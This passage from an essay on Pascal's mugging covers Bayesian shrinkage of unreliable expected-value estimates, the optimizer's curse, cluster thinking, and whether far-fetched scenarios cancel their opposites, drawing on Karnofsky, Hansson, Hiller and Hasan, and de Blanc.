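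Thorstad and Chappell also disagreed about who has the burden of proof. Thorstad thought that strong claims about the far future should have a tiny probability until someone argues otherwise. Chappell replied that people can reasonably disagree about which claims are strong, so nobody can treat their own priors as the default and demand that everyone else provide the arguments. For example, Thorstad seemed to assume that humans couldn't settle other star systems within 2,000 years, and Chappell thought that was the extreme claim.

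Chappell does accept such a default in some cases. In an exchange with Vasco Grilo, included in *All of Richard Y Chappell's Comments + Replies*, Chappell was inclined to treat the astronomical stakes a mugger claims as a sign that the claim is proportionately improbable, but found astronomical stakes from preventing extinction much more credible. Both philosophers therefore think some high-stakes stories deserve almost no credence, but they disagree about whether the time of perils is one of them.

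Counting possibilities can't settle how low the probability should be, because the answer depends on how someone lists them, as with the doctors' diagnoses and the car that wouldn't start. If you divide the future by the general course of the risk, there are only a few options, such as staying high, falling or rising, and a fall looks quite likely. But if you divide it into detailed histories, every one of them is extremely improbable.

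Both sides also involve small numbers. Anyone who gives humanity even a 10% chance of surviving another million centuries must think the average risk over that time is below about 2.3 in a million per century. Most of those low risks apply only if humanity has already survived for a very long time, so this estimate is less extreme than it sounds, though it may seem just as overconfident as giving the time of perils a probability of 10⁻¹⁵. By the 3/n rule, people who had survived half a million centuries could put the risk per century below about 6 in a million from their record alone.

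The time of perils deserves to be taken more seriously than the Christmas carols. David Mathers, another commenter, pointed out that it is much less specific, that people have argued that the risk is high now, and above all that humans generally want to survive and may keep working to reduce the risk, whereas hardly anyone wants endless carols. But these reasons don't show that the risk would fall by a factor of 100,000 or stay low for a million centuries, and the largest estimates of the future's value depend on both.

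Chappell is right that we can't dismiss the hypothesis just because it is probably false. Thorstad is right that a probability of 1% needs support, but so does a probability of 10⁻¹⁵. The arguments about human motives and settling other stars are at least the right kind of evidence, because they bear on whether the probability is above or below one in 100,000.

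## Correcting an estimate for its own unreliability

A startling estimate is often worth believing in part. Shrinkage is a way to decide how much to believe it. The reasoner moves the estimate towards what they expected beforehand, and moves it further the less reliable it is. This seems to let them consider far-fetched claims without accepting the numbers or dismissing the claims in advance.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out a well-known version of this correction in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally* (2011). He was arguing against donors who multiply several rough guesses to get a huge figure for the good a charity does per dollar, then trust it because it seems as likely to be too low as too high.

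### Beer ratings and bell curves

Most people would rather eat at a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars than at one with three reviews averaging 5. Karnofsky found a formula that fits this preference on BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers. The site in effect gave every beer ten extra reviews at the average score for all beers, which was 3.66. With this formula, three five-star reviews produce a rating of (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13, or about 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 produce about 4.70.

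An estimate of how much good an act does doesn't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky judged its reliability by the spread of its likely errors. In the model, the values of possible acts follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so an average act has a value of 0. Someone estimates that a particular act is worth x, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is σ.

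Bayes's rule says to weight each possible true value v by how common it is and by how likely it was to produce the estimate x. The first weight is proportional to e^(−v²/2) and the second to e^(−(x−v)²/2σ²). Multiplying them adds the exponents, and the result is another bell curve. Its mean is at its peak, where the slope of the combined exponent is zero:

−v + (x − v)/σ² = 0, so v = x / (1 + σ²)

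More generally, the corrected value is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by 1 divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation). The table shows corrected values for an estimate of 10.

| Standard deviation of the error | Corrected value |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 |

### Applying the model to Pascal's mugging

Karnofsky then considered an estimate X so rough that the right answer could easily be 0 or 2X, and gave its error a standard deviation of X. Replacing both x and σ with X in the formula gives a corrected value of X/(X² + 1).

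For X = 10, the corrected value is 10/101, or about 0.1. For X = 1,000, it is 1,000/1,000,001, or about 0.001, so a claim a hundred times larger has a corrected value about a hundred times smaller. The corrected value is highest at X = 1, where it is 0.5. Above that, a mugger who raises the stakes weakens the case for paying.

A flat discount doesn't have this effect. Someone who assumes a 99.99% chance that the estimate is worthless still values the act at 0.0001X, which grows without limit as X does. When X is 1,000, this value is 0.1, a hundred times more than in Karnofsky's model.

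More evidence makes large claims more credible. In GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, a follow-up from November 2011, Karnofsky supposed that K independent, equally rough estimates all come to X. The variance of their combined error then falls to X²/K, and the corrected value becomes KX/(X² + K). With a hundred estimates, the corrected value is 5 if X is 10, but only 0.1 if X is 1,000. Karnofsky warned that real estimates of a charity's effects are far from independent, because they tend to share data and simplifications. He recommended checking a charity's claims from many different angles.

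### Why the top of a list is usually overrated

Errors also matter when someone compares many estimates and picks the highest, because the one picked tends to be too high. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) imagined three options, each with a true value of zero. An analyst estimates each option with an independent error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so an analyst who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that much, even though each estimate was unbiased.

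The problem is smaller when the options' true values differ. If they are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07 and the analyst picks the best option 98% of the time. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007). The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error.

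The analyst may still be making the best available choice. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the mistake is to take the winning estimate at face value afterwards. A commenter compared this to bidding for a contract, where the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost and may lose money.

The curse gets worse as the list gets longer. The best of 30 equal options looks about 2 standard deviations too good, and the best of 100 about 2.5. For a list of possible disasters, it makes sense to measure errors in powers of ten. If 100 hypotheses each have a true probability of one in a million, and the typical error is a factor of ten, the most alarming one will look about 10^2.5, or roughly 300, times too probable. Its estimated probability will be about one in 3,000, which is about three times the true probability of all 100 combined.

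In that example the ranking is pure noise, so the right correction is to give every item the same probability. On a real list some items are more likely than others, so the reasoner has to work out how much of the variation is real. One way is to have people judge the same items again later, without seeing their first answers. The differences between the two sets of answers show how large the noise is, and subtracting its variance from the total variance leaves the real variation.

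If the noise and the real differences are both typically a factor of ten, the formula halves each guess's distance from the typical item, measured in powers of ten. The top item out of 100 will look about 3,500 times as likely as the typical one, but a better central estimate is about 60 times. The formula doesn't correct errors that all the guesses share, because the average it shrinks them towards contains the same errors.

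Shrinkage can also change how options rank when some estimates are less reliable than others. A comment under *The Optimizer’s Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu, which found that if reliability varies enough between options, picking the one with the highest estimate can be a predictable mistake.

### How fast the error grows with the claim

Karnofsky's result for the mugger depends on the assumption that an estimate's error is as large as the estimate itself. Toby Ord, commenting under the follow-up post, agreed that the error should grow with the claim but doubted that it should grow so fast. He suggested half the estimate or its square root as alternatives, and the choice makes a big difference to the result.

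| Standard deviation of the error | Corrected value of a claim of 10 | Corrected value of a claim of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 1 | 100 |
| Square root of X | 0.91 | 0.999 |
| Half of X | 0.38 | 0.004 |
| Equal to X | 0.1 | 0.001 |

Increasing an estimate X lowers its corrected value only if the error grows faster than the square root of X. Karnofsky replied that for back-of-the-envelope estimates, the chance that the right answer is zero or less should stay the same however large X is, which requires the error to be proportional to X.

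The assumption is convincing for a mugger's claim. If the error were the square root of the claim, a claim of 1,000 would be more than 31 standard deviations above zero, so naming a larger number would make it practically certain that the mugger could do some good. But the assumption doesn't suit a large estimate that comes from careful measurement.

### Thin tails and fat tails

The model also depends on the shape of the prior. Under a normal distribution, very high values are almost impossible. Kaas (2013), in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, noted that a value ten standard deviations above the mean is about 10²² times less likely than the mean. Kaas argued that the model rejects huge claims mainly because its prior virtually rules them out in advance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which paid for the post, is an interested party because it is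 a charity concerned with risks from AI.

History doesn't fit such a prior. Carl Shulman noted in a comment on the follow-up post that vaccination in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical lifesaving spending in rich ones. Under a normal distribution, the chance that a charity is more than seven standard deviations above the median is one in hundreds of billions. No evidence could convince someone who held this prior that the smallpox vaccine had done far more good than ordinary charity.

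Karnofsky agreed that a normal prior over lives saved was unreasonable and proposed a lognormal one. Shulman thought that this still gave too little probability to very large values, and drew an absurd conclusion from it. If humanity has a long future, then tracking asteroids, which has been cheap, was immensely valuable. But under this prior, almost nothing is that valuable, so humanity probably doesn't have a long future, which nobody should be able to work out just by thinking about charities.

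A lognormal prior also weakens the correction because shrinking the logarithm gives a median, while expected value depends on the average, which is higher.

Shrinkage doesn't require a bell curve, as Kaas showed with an imaginary invention. The invention has a 49.99% chance of being worth nothing, a 50% chance of being worth 1, and a 0.01% chance of being worth 100, so its expected value is 0.51. An analysis of the invention gives the true value half the time and otherwise gives one of the three values at random. A result of 100 is therefore four times as likely if the true value is 100 as if it is not. That result raises the expected value only to about 0.54, because the chance that the invention is worth 100 is still only about 0.04%. If that chance had been 1% at the start, the same result would have raised the expected value from 1.5 to about 4.4.

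Karnofsky thought the important question was whether the prior probability of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. Kaas tested this with a power law, a distribution with a much fatter tail. In the example, one charity in 1,000 saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. The second benefit is 100 times as large but a thousandth as likely, so the larger claim starts with only a tenfold disadvantage, which evidence ten times as strong would offset.

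If the tail is fatter still, so that the probability falls more slowly than X rises, larger claims have higher expected value from the start and the mugger's argument succeeds again. The mathematics of shrinkage doesn't determine which kind of tail is right.

### All-or-nothing cases

A programme to detect asteroids is very likely to achieve nothing and has a tiny chance of saving everybody. A normal curve describes these outcomes badly. If the estimate is X lives saved, with a standard error of X, the curve implies a chance of about 2% that the programme causes at least as many deaths as it was expected to prevent, and it is hard to see how looking for asteroids could do that.

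Kaas suggested treating such a programme as a bet that either achieves the estimated benefit or fails completely. Asteroids like the one that killed the dinosaurs hit Earth about once every 100 million years, so the chance of one in any century is about one in a million. Eliminating that risk for a century would save roughly 10,000 lives on average. Astronomers had spent about $100 million to rule out an imminent impact of this size, or around $10,000 per life saved. Kaas put the cost for the best international aid at $1,000 per life saved. Counting only present lives, the asteroid programme was about ten times less cost-effective than aid. It would match aid if humanity's whole future matters ten times as much as everybody now alive.

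If the estimate has a probability p of being right, the programme's expected value is p times the estimated benefit. A larger benefit makes the programme more attractive unless p falls at least as fast as the benefit rises. For a mugger, p plausibly does fall, because the mugger made up the number. For asteroids, the main figure comes from the record of past impacts, and counting more people who would die in an impact doesn't make the impact less likely.

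Two other objections concern how people use the model. One of Karnofsky's charts combined the usual prior with an estimate of 10 and an error of only 1. In a comment on the LessWrong version of the 2011 post, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the prior and the estimate barely overlap. If both were right, an estimate that high would occur about once in a trillion cases, so it makes more sense to conclude that one of them is wrong than to accept the combined estimate of 5. Kaas also warned against correcting an estimate twice. If an expert has already cut a raw figure of 8 to 4 because large effects are rare, a reader who halves it again for the same reason ends up with 2.

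### Karnofsky's answer

In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, Karnofsky (2014) denied that the argument relied on thin tails or ruled out charities that try to prevent human extinction. He had long considered reducing the risk of global catastrophes a promising cause. He meant to reject only weak cases for such charities, especially those that go from "I shouldn't be overconfident" to a probability of one in a million, and then to an enormous expected value.

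His main reply was that the prior describes how good an act would look to a better-informed version of the reasoner, not how well it will turn out. If a naive investor picks 100 shares, several may make enormous gains, yet each may have been a bad bet when the investor bought it. Similarly, humanity could have a vast future without any particular donation being an extraordinary opportunity to influence it.

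This answers Shulman's doomsday argument, since the prior no longer implies anything about how long humanity will last. But it adds the assumption that extraordinary opportunities are rare even for people who look for them. Karnofsky supported this assumption by comparing giving to a market in which other people have probably already found the best bargains. The comparison is more plausible for causes with many well-informed donors than for a risk that hardly anyone has studied.

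He also argued that a sufficiently vague estimate should barely change a prior of any shape. Suppose a donor's best guess is that a donation has a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10⁵⁰ future lives, which gives an expected value of 10⁴⁴ lives. If the donor thinks the right figure could equally well have any number of zeros up to 49, the estimate gives almost no reason to favour one value over another, and the donor should go back to what they expected of donations in general.

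Karnofsky's worked example used medians because, as he explained in a later note, very fat tails had produced unrealistically high averages. This is a weakness because expected value is an average. A one-in-a-million chance of saving 10⁴⁹ lives adds 10⁴³ lives to the average but barely changes the median. To reject the donation, he needs either a thinner tail or a reason to decide by something other than the average.

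His way of combining models also matters. He multiplied their probability distributions together, so any value that is nearly impossible under one model stays nearly impossible in the result. This makes sense when the models are like two thermometers measuring the same thing. If one model is right and the other is wrong, the reasoner should take a weighted average of their distributions, as in the formula for argument error. Then, even if the alarming model has only a 1% chance of being right, the average includes 1% of its expected value.

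### Choosing what to shrink towards

BeerAdvocate could calculate the average score of all its beers, but nobody has a similar figure for the good that charities do, and it isn't clear which average to use. Karnofsky asked whether a charity that treats intestinal worms should be compared with other deworming charities, with health charities, with all charities, or with everything people do to help others. BeerAdvocate also had no formal reason for adding ten average reviews instead of one or 100. Karnofsky believed that the site had once used a larger number, and that lowering it had changed the rankings dramatically.

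David Barry, a commenter under the 2011 post, showed how much the assumed spread matters. He took an estimate of $100 per life saved and supposed that it came from the top 5% of charities. The typical charity then needs about $4,500 to save a life if the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but only about $260 if they differ by a factor of ten.

Choosing a reference class is harder for disasters that have never happened. Cooling a cubic metre of copper belongs to the class of all physics experiments, and if there have been a million of them without a catastrophe, the 3/n rule puts the risk below three in a million. It also belongs to the class of very cold detectors of 20 litres or more, where five harmless cases only put the risk below 45%. The larger class has more data, but most of its members have little in common with the experiment people are worried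 about.

Karnofsky thought that people often do better with an intuitive prior that draws on many reference classes than with a formal one that leaves out most of what they know. He admitted that relying on an intuitive prior can become an excuse for believing what one wants. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) goes further and argues that it is a mistake to express all uncertainty in precise probabilities. On that view, a formal correction may only replace one made-up number with two others, the prior and the size of the error.

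### One chain of reasoning or many viewpoints

Karnofsky's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, 2014) contrasts two ways of making such decisions. Someone using sequence thinking puts everything into one model, makes a best guess at each step and accepts whatever follows. Someone using cluster thinking considers what several viewpoints would each recommend, and limits each one's influence according to how reliable it is.

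He compared a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker might halve the estimate for vaccines twice, once for optimistic evidence and once for doubts about the organisation. They might cut the estimate for the space charity by 95% for speculative calculations, then by 75% for a weaker organisation, 80% for less support from experts and 95% for the poorer track record of charities of that type. These cuts leave 1/4 of the first estimate and 1/8,000 of the second. If the original estimate for space colonisation was more than 2,000 times the one for vaccines, the space charity still has the higher estimate.

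A cluster thinker counts that result as one point in favour of the space charity. The quality of the organisation, expert opinion and track records all favour vaccines, and the cluster thinker trusts them more. Under this approach, a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times better than another gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times better.

Karnofsky's best reason for this is that one wrong probability can make the product of many badly wrong. Robin Hanson argued for cryonics from ten propositions, each with a probability of 50–80%. If one of those probabilities should have been one in 100,000, the conclusion is too high by a factor of at least 50,000, and nothing else in the calculation would reveal the error. Karnofsky also noted that if one part of a forecasting system differed from the others by a factor of ten billion, its designers would suspect a coding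 error.

Cluster thinking can miss real differences. Karnofsky accepted that it might give "this charity is better run" as much weight as "that charity's goal is 200 billion times as important". He said he at first resisted several ideas that he later considered extremely important, including the greater cost-effectiveness of aid to poor countries, because they looked like naive chains of logic. He recommended sequence thinking for exploring a question and cluster thinking for the final choice, and thought the world needed more sequence thinking.

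Limiting the influence of shaky arguments is a sensible precaution for someone who has to act on them, but it doesn't follow from the rules of probability, under which a very large difference can outweigh a lot of doubt. The precaution works only if the viewpoints are really separate.

### Shrinking a list of disasters

Karnofsky recommended correcting the estimate of an act's overall value, not the separate probabilities inside a model. But the case for shrinkage also applies to a list of guessed probabilities, as long as the reasoner has some idea of how likely such scenarios usually are.

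Suppose the typical scenario on a list has a one-in-a-million chance, and the real probabilities typically differ from that by a factor of ten. As with the engineer's valves, the average probability is then about 14 times the typical figure, or 14 in a million. Someone has made a wild guess at the probability of scenario A, which could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, and a careful estimate for scenario B, which is typically wrong by a factor of two.

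| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 1,000 in a million | 100 in a million |
| Typical error | Factor of 100 | Factor of 2 |
| Middle of the range after correction | 4 in a million | 68 in a million |
| Average after correction | 33 in a million | 85 in a million |

A looked ten times as likely as B at first, but after the correction it is less than half as likely. A's corrected average is still more than twice the average for the whole list. Even if the guess about A had contained no information, the correction would have left A at the prior of 14 in a million, because an estimate that deserves no trust is a reason to fall back on the prior rather than assume zero.

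A high but unreliable estimate can also be a reason to investigate, and setting it to zero removes that reason. If a second, independent assessment of A, as careful as the one for B, also came to one in 1,000, A's corrected probability would rise to about one in 1,400, well above B's.

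## Whether a scenario and its opposite cancel out

Some people think there is no need to estimate how likely a far-fetched disaster is, because its opposite is just as likely. Cooling a lump of copper might destroy the world, but it might also reveal physics that later saves the world. If these possibilities offset each other, the physicists can forget about both and decide on ordinary grounds such as cost. The argument has four steps:

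1. Every scenario in which an act causes a disaster has an opposite scenario in which refraining from the act causes an equally large one.
2. The evidence favours neither scenario.
3. The two scenarios are therefore equally probable.
4. Equal chances of equal disasters count equally against acting and refraining, so they can't affect the choice and people can ignore both.

Two scenarios cancel out if they are equally probable and equally bad. If acting and refraining each carry a one-in-a-billion chance of killing 10 billion people, each option causes 10 expected deaths, and subtracting 10 from both sides doesn't change the comparison. It is much harder to justify concluding that the scenarios are equally probable because the evidence favours neither.

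### Many gods

The argument began as a reply to Pascal's wager. *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (Hájek 2003) credits Denis Diderot with starting what is now called the many-gods objection by pointing out that there may be more than one God to consider. Yudkowsky's example of a rival God is a "Professor God" who lets only atheists into heaven.

If the rewards are infinite, the objection works even when the two gods aren't equally likely. Suppose someone gives Pascal's God a probability of 10% and Professor God a probability of one in a trillion. Belief and unbelief both still have infinite expected value, so expected value gives no reason to prefer either.

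The same arithmetic makes every other act equally good. Hájek notes that someone could toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads, and half of infinity is still infinity. Going for a beer also has infinite expected value, since the drinker might end up believing in God anyway. A natural repair, which Hájek and Jackson discuss, is to prefer a 90% chance of an infinite reward to a 10% chance of one. But under that rule, Professor God offsets Pascal's God only if the two are equally likely.

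GeniusNZ, a commenter under *Pascal's Mugging*, argued in 2007 that a god who punishes belief might mirror one who rewards it, but any asymmetry between them leaves a reason to wager one way or the other. Another commenter replied that there are infinitely many conceivable rewards and punishments for each act, so the incentives must balance. That doesn't follow, because two infinite lists of incentives can have very different totals.

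### Manson and the precautionary principle

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson used the many-gods objection against a version of the precautionary principle, the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry. Turner and Hartzell summarise his analysis in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004). Every version of the principle specifies a kind of harm, how much must be known about whether an activity causes it, and a remedy. In the version Manson called the "catastrophe principle", the harm is catastrophic, and the bare possibility that the activity causes it is enough to require the remedy. Manson objected that any remedy could also lead to a catastrophe.

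*Pascal and decision theory*, a chapter in a 2003 book on Pascal, has an example with the same structure. In one plausible model, burning fossil fuel warms the planet until humans die out. In another, cutting fossil fuel use wrecks the world economy, which leads to nuclear war, a nuclear winter and extinction. Someone who must avoid every action that could lead to extinction therefore can't keep burning fossil fuel or cut back on it.

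This argument defeats the catastrophe principle whether or not the two routes are equally likely, because the principle ignores probabilities and so requires contradictory actions. But it doesn't show that the dangers cancel, because anyone who uses probabilities can still ask which model has better support and how likely each step from economic collapse to extinction is.

A supporter of precaution could therefore avoid Manson's objection by requiring some evidence of danger before acting. But Turner and Hartzell point out that the more evidence is required, the fewer uncertain cases the precautionary principle covers, even though it was proposed for uncertain cases.

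### When nothing links the act to the outcome

Cancellation looks most convincing when an act has no connection with the disaster. Tom McCabe, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, gave the example of typing "QWERTYUIOP". If our world is a simulation with eccentric rulers, typing those letters might cause nearly infinite suffering but might equally prevent it, and nobody hesitates to type them.

Nick Tarleton disagreed with McCabe about the mugger but agreed about the letters. He thought that with no evidence either way, only the priors matter, and that these are the same as far as anyone knows. Yudkowsky asked whether they were *exactly* the same, since the two scenarios are different and calculating both priors might give different numbers. With a complexity-based prior, one extra bit in the description of the opposite scenario would make it half as likely.

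For ordinary decisions, it is more useful to ask whether the disaster is more likely if someone types the letters than if they don't. If it isn't, there is no need to invent an opposite scenario to cancel it out.

Hansson's *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005) uses this question to test arguments about nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small devices. Critics had warned that nanotechnology would divide the world into people who have it and people who don't. The same could be said of almost any useful new technology, including whatever researchers would develop with the money instead, so the warning isn't a reason to avoid nanotechnology in particular. Similarly, nearly any act could start a quarrel that ends in a war, so that possibility is no reason to avoid one act rather than another.

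Another of his tests is to look for an opposite effect of the same act. Robots the size of insects might be used in attacks, but they might also help countries watch each other and so reduce the risk of war. If the second effect is at least as plausible and important as the first, the mere possibility of attacks isn't a sufficient argument against the robots.

Hansson explains in a note that "no less plausible" includes cases where nobody can tell which effect is more plausible. This is a fair rule of debate, because someone who offers only a possibility can't complain when an opponent offers another. But two effects whose plausibility nobody can compare may still have very different probabilities. Hansson also says that when the effects are equally important, the test removes the argument against the act without providing one in favour.

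A mere possibility can be decisive when nothing of similar weight opposes it. In Hansson's example, a visitor to an arms factory puts a newly made pistol to their head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Nobody has any reason to think the pistol is loaded, but "it can be loaded" is a good enough reason to stop. Only a far-fetched scenario would make not pulling the trigger equally dangerous.

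### What a threat changes

McCabe thought the mugger's threat was like the typed letters. The mugger might kill people even if the listener pays, or spare them if the listener refuses. Tarleton replied that someone who says "I will kill these people unless you pay" gives at least a little evidence that they will. Another commenter added that people keep their word more often than chance would predict.

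Even if the mugger is only slightly more likely to carry out the threat than to do the reverse, the difference in expected deaths can be large. Suppose there is only a 10⁻²⁰ chance that the mugger has the claimed powers. If the mugger does have them, there is a 51% chance that refusing leads to the deaths and paying prevents them, and a 49% chance of the reverse. The probabilities of these two outcomes then differ by 2 × 10⁻²². With 10³⁰ victims, refusing leads to 200 million more expected deaths than paying, and the mugger in Yudkowsky's story threatens far more people than that 10³⁰.

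In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023), a mugger promises Pascal an enormous number of happy days in exchange for his wallet. A stranger interrupts to defend cancellation. The stranger points out that one of the mugger's friends might give Pascal the same reward *because* he refused, a possibility Pascal overlooked because the mugger described only the other one. The stranger thinks Pascal has no reason to expect more in total from the far-fetched rewards for paying than from the far-fetched rewards for refusing.

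Hiller and Hasan don't think every small risk is cancelled by its opposite. Driving a car has a slight chance of making the climate worse and a smaller chance of making it better, so the two don't cancel. They also consider the risk that the mugger is about to knock Pascal out. That risk can be divided into tiny risks, one for each quadrillionth of a second, but stepping away makes each of them less likely, so Pascal should step away.

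They also argue that the mugger's words are evidence against having magic powers, because a being who could hand out quadrillions of happy days would have little need for a wallet. This seems right. If such a being is 1,000 times less likely than an ordinary crook to ask for a wallet, the request divides the odds of magic powers by 1,000. But that reduces the chance of a reward from this mugger whether Pascal pays or refuses. A being who promises to reward payment is presumably still a little more likely to reward payment than refusal, so the two chances aren't equal.

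Hiller and Hasan need the other imaginable benefactors to offset that difference, since some would reward paying and others refusing. If those benefactors balance exactly, the mugger's promise still favours paying. If they don't, the imbalance could be far larger than the promise's effect and could favour either choice, so the failure of cancellation is not an argument for paying. A commenter called Andrew similarly told Yudkowsky that the calculation might have the wrong sign. Yudkowsky replied that a negative difference would be just as bad, since tiny probabilities would still determine the decision.

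### What is left over

How much remains after cancelling depends on the stakes as well as on how close the probabilities are. Suppose acting has a 1.0-in-a-billion chance of killing 10 billion people and refraining has a 0.9-in-a-billion chance. The expected number of deaths is 10 from acting and 9 from refraining, so most of the risk cancels and a difference of one expected death is left to affect the choice.

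The table keeps the same two probabilities and raises the stakes. The last row uses the number of future people that Bentham's Bulldog assumed.

| Lives at stake | Expected deaths from acting | Expected deaths from refraining | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 10¹⁶ | 10 million | 9 million | 1 million |
| 10⁵² | 10⁴³ | 9 × 10⁴² | 10⁴² |

To keep the difference below one life, the two probabilities must match to within 1 divided by the number of lives at stake. If they are near one in a billion, they must agree to about one digit in the first row, seven in the second and 43 in the third. In a comment on XiXiDu's post, RowanE argued that saying "abracadabra" was as likely to harm the simulated humanities as to help them. Another commenter, solipsist, replied that for stakes of 3^^^^3 the two probabilities would have to match to log₁₀(3^^^^3) decimal places, a number itself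 far too long to write out.

When only present people are at stake, a scenario and its opposite may both be so improbable that the difference between their probabilities amounts to less than one expected life, even if one is a thousand times as likely as the other. People can then ignore both as too improbable to matter, without claiming that they are equally likely.

RowanE then asked what was wrong with being agnostic about which scenario was more likely. Suppose someone knows that one option has a 1.0 in a billion chance of leading to catastrophe and the other a 0.9 in a billion chance, but thinks acting is as likely to be the safer option as the more dangerous one. With 10 billion lives at stake, the expected loss is 9.5 lives whether they act or not, so the scenarios do cancel for this decision. But if they could find out which option was safer, they would choose it and reduce the expected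 loss to 9 lives. The information would save half a life in expectation, or half a million if 10¹⁶ lives were at stake.

In reply, solipsist argued that when the stakes are vast, learning which of two opposing scenarios outweighs the other can be worth more than almost anything else a person could do. The scenarios also cancel only if someone is exactly evenly split between them. Someone who is 51% sure that acting is more dangerous than refraining, with 10¹⁶ lives at stake, should expect acting to lead to 20,000 more deaths.

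Information about whether a scenario outweighs its opposite is useful only if someone can get it. Engineers can study whether a safety device causes more accidents than it prevents, but nobody knows how to investigate what simulated rulers think of typed letters. Even so, a person who maximises expected value might have to spend their life trying, because a tiny chance of finding out could be worth more than everything else they might do.

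### Infinitely many scenarios

This problem doesn't require a mugger. In a comment on *Strongmanning Pascal's Mugging* (Pentashagon, 2013), a user named Kindly suggested that anyone can form the hypothesis that sending Kindly $5 will save 3^^^3 people from torture. There are endless hypotheses like this. Yudkowsky replied that nothing makes their consequences cancel exactly, or keeps them cancelled as new evidence arrives.

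The mathematician Peter de Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that the sum may not exist. In his proof, an agent is about to act in an unknown environment. It gives a positive probability to every computable rule for how the environment might respond that fits what it has seen so far. These probabilities can shrink quickly along the list of rules, but each must stay above a minimum that a computer could calculate. The agent's utility, meaning how much it values an outcome, is computable and has no upper or lower limit.

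The proof compares how fast values can grow with how fast probabilities can shrink:

1. Take the first n computer programs on a numbered list, and let B(n) be the largest output from any of them that finishes. No function that a computer can calculate stays above B(n) for ever, because some program on the list could calculate that function and then output a larger number.
2. For each B(n), the agent's list includes a rule under which the act leads to an outcome worth at least B(n), either as a gain or as a loss.
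3. A computer can calculate an upper limit on 1 divided by that rule's probability. B(n) exceeds this limit for infinitely many values of n.
4. For those rules, probability times value is therefore at least 1 in size.

An infinite sum has a finite total only if its terms shrink towards zero, and infinitely many of these terms don't. A computable utility function therefore has a well-defined expected value in this setting only if it is bounded, meaning no outcome's value goes beyond some fixed limit.

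*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that keeps acting and observing. If only the possible gains are unlimited, the expected value of any plan is either infinite or undefined. If gains and losses are both unlimited, the expected value is always undefined, so the agent can't use it to choose between plans. More observations don't help, because infinitely many rules will fit any finite record.

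Matching gains and losses can fail to cancel if there are infinitely many of them. Suppose the nth gain has a probability of 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ and is worth 2ⁿ⁺¹/n lives, with an equally likely loss of the same size. The probabilities add to 1. Each gain adds 1/n expected lives and each loss subtracts 1/n, but the total depends on the order of addition.

| Order | Sum | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Each gain next to its own loss | 1 − 1 + 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/3 + … | 0 |
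| Two gains for every loss | 1 + 1/2 − 1 + 1/3 + 1/4 − 1/2 + … | 0.69 |
| Two losses for every gain | −1 − 1/2 + 1 − 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/2 − … | −0.69 |

Every gain and every loss appears exactly once in each row. In the second row the losses always lag behind the gains, but the list never ends, so none is left out. Other orders can produce any total. De Blanc's sums are even worse because their terms don't shrink, so they never settle on a total. For example, the running total of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … alternates between 1 and 0 for ever.

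This is a problem for Hiller and Hasan, who say that people can ignore a series of far-fetched possibilities if they can match it one-to-one with an opposite series. They could insist on adding each scenario next to its opposite, which seems the natural order. But the scenarios don't come in any particular order, so this would be an extra rule for making decisions.

De Blanc suggests several solutions, including considering fewer hypotheses, and thinks the simplest may be to limit utility. A limit would also restrict the remainder when a scenario and its opposite nearly cancel. If no outcome can count for more than 10 billion lives, a difference in probability of 0.1 in a billion can never be worth more than one life. However, *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that any limit seems arbitrary. A mugger can still exploit a limit that is too high. If the limit is too low, an immortal being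 that reached it would have no reason to do anything more, and someone trying to reduce human suffering might stop caring while much of it remained.

The convergence problem doesn't arise for a list of a few hundred disasters, because a finite list of finite values has the same total in any order.

### Checking whether opposites really balance

Sometimes people have a positive reason to think that two chances are equal. Suppose a fair coin decided which of two identical boxes contains a bomb. Opening the left box is then exactly as dangerous as opening the right one, and the two risks cancel. People can conclude this because they know how the bomb was placed. They can also conclude that chances cancel when they have good evidence that an act has no effect on an outcome.

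The two stories about cold copper have no such symmetry. To offset the chance that cooling kills everybody, the experiment would have to prevent an extinction that would otherwise happen. Suppose there is a 1% chance that humanity is heading for such an extinction, and a one-in-10-million chance that physics learned from the copper would prevent it. The experiment then has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction, which would offset a one-in-a-billion danger. If the chance that the physics helps is one in a million instead, the benefit is ten times the danger. These chances don't depend on whether very cold matter is deadly, so the benefit and the danger would match only by coincidence, and someone who says they cancel is assuming that they match.

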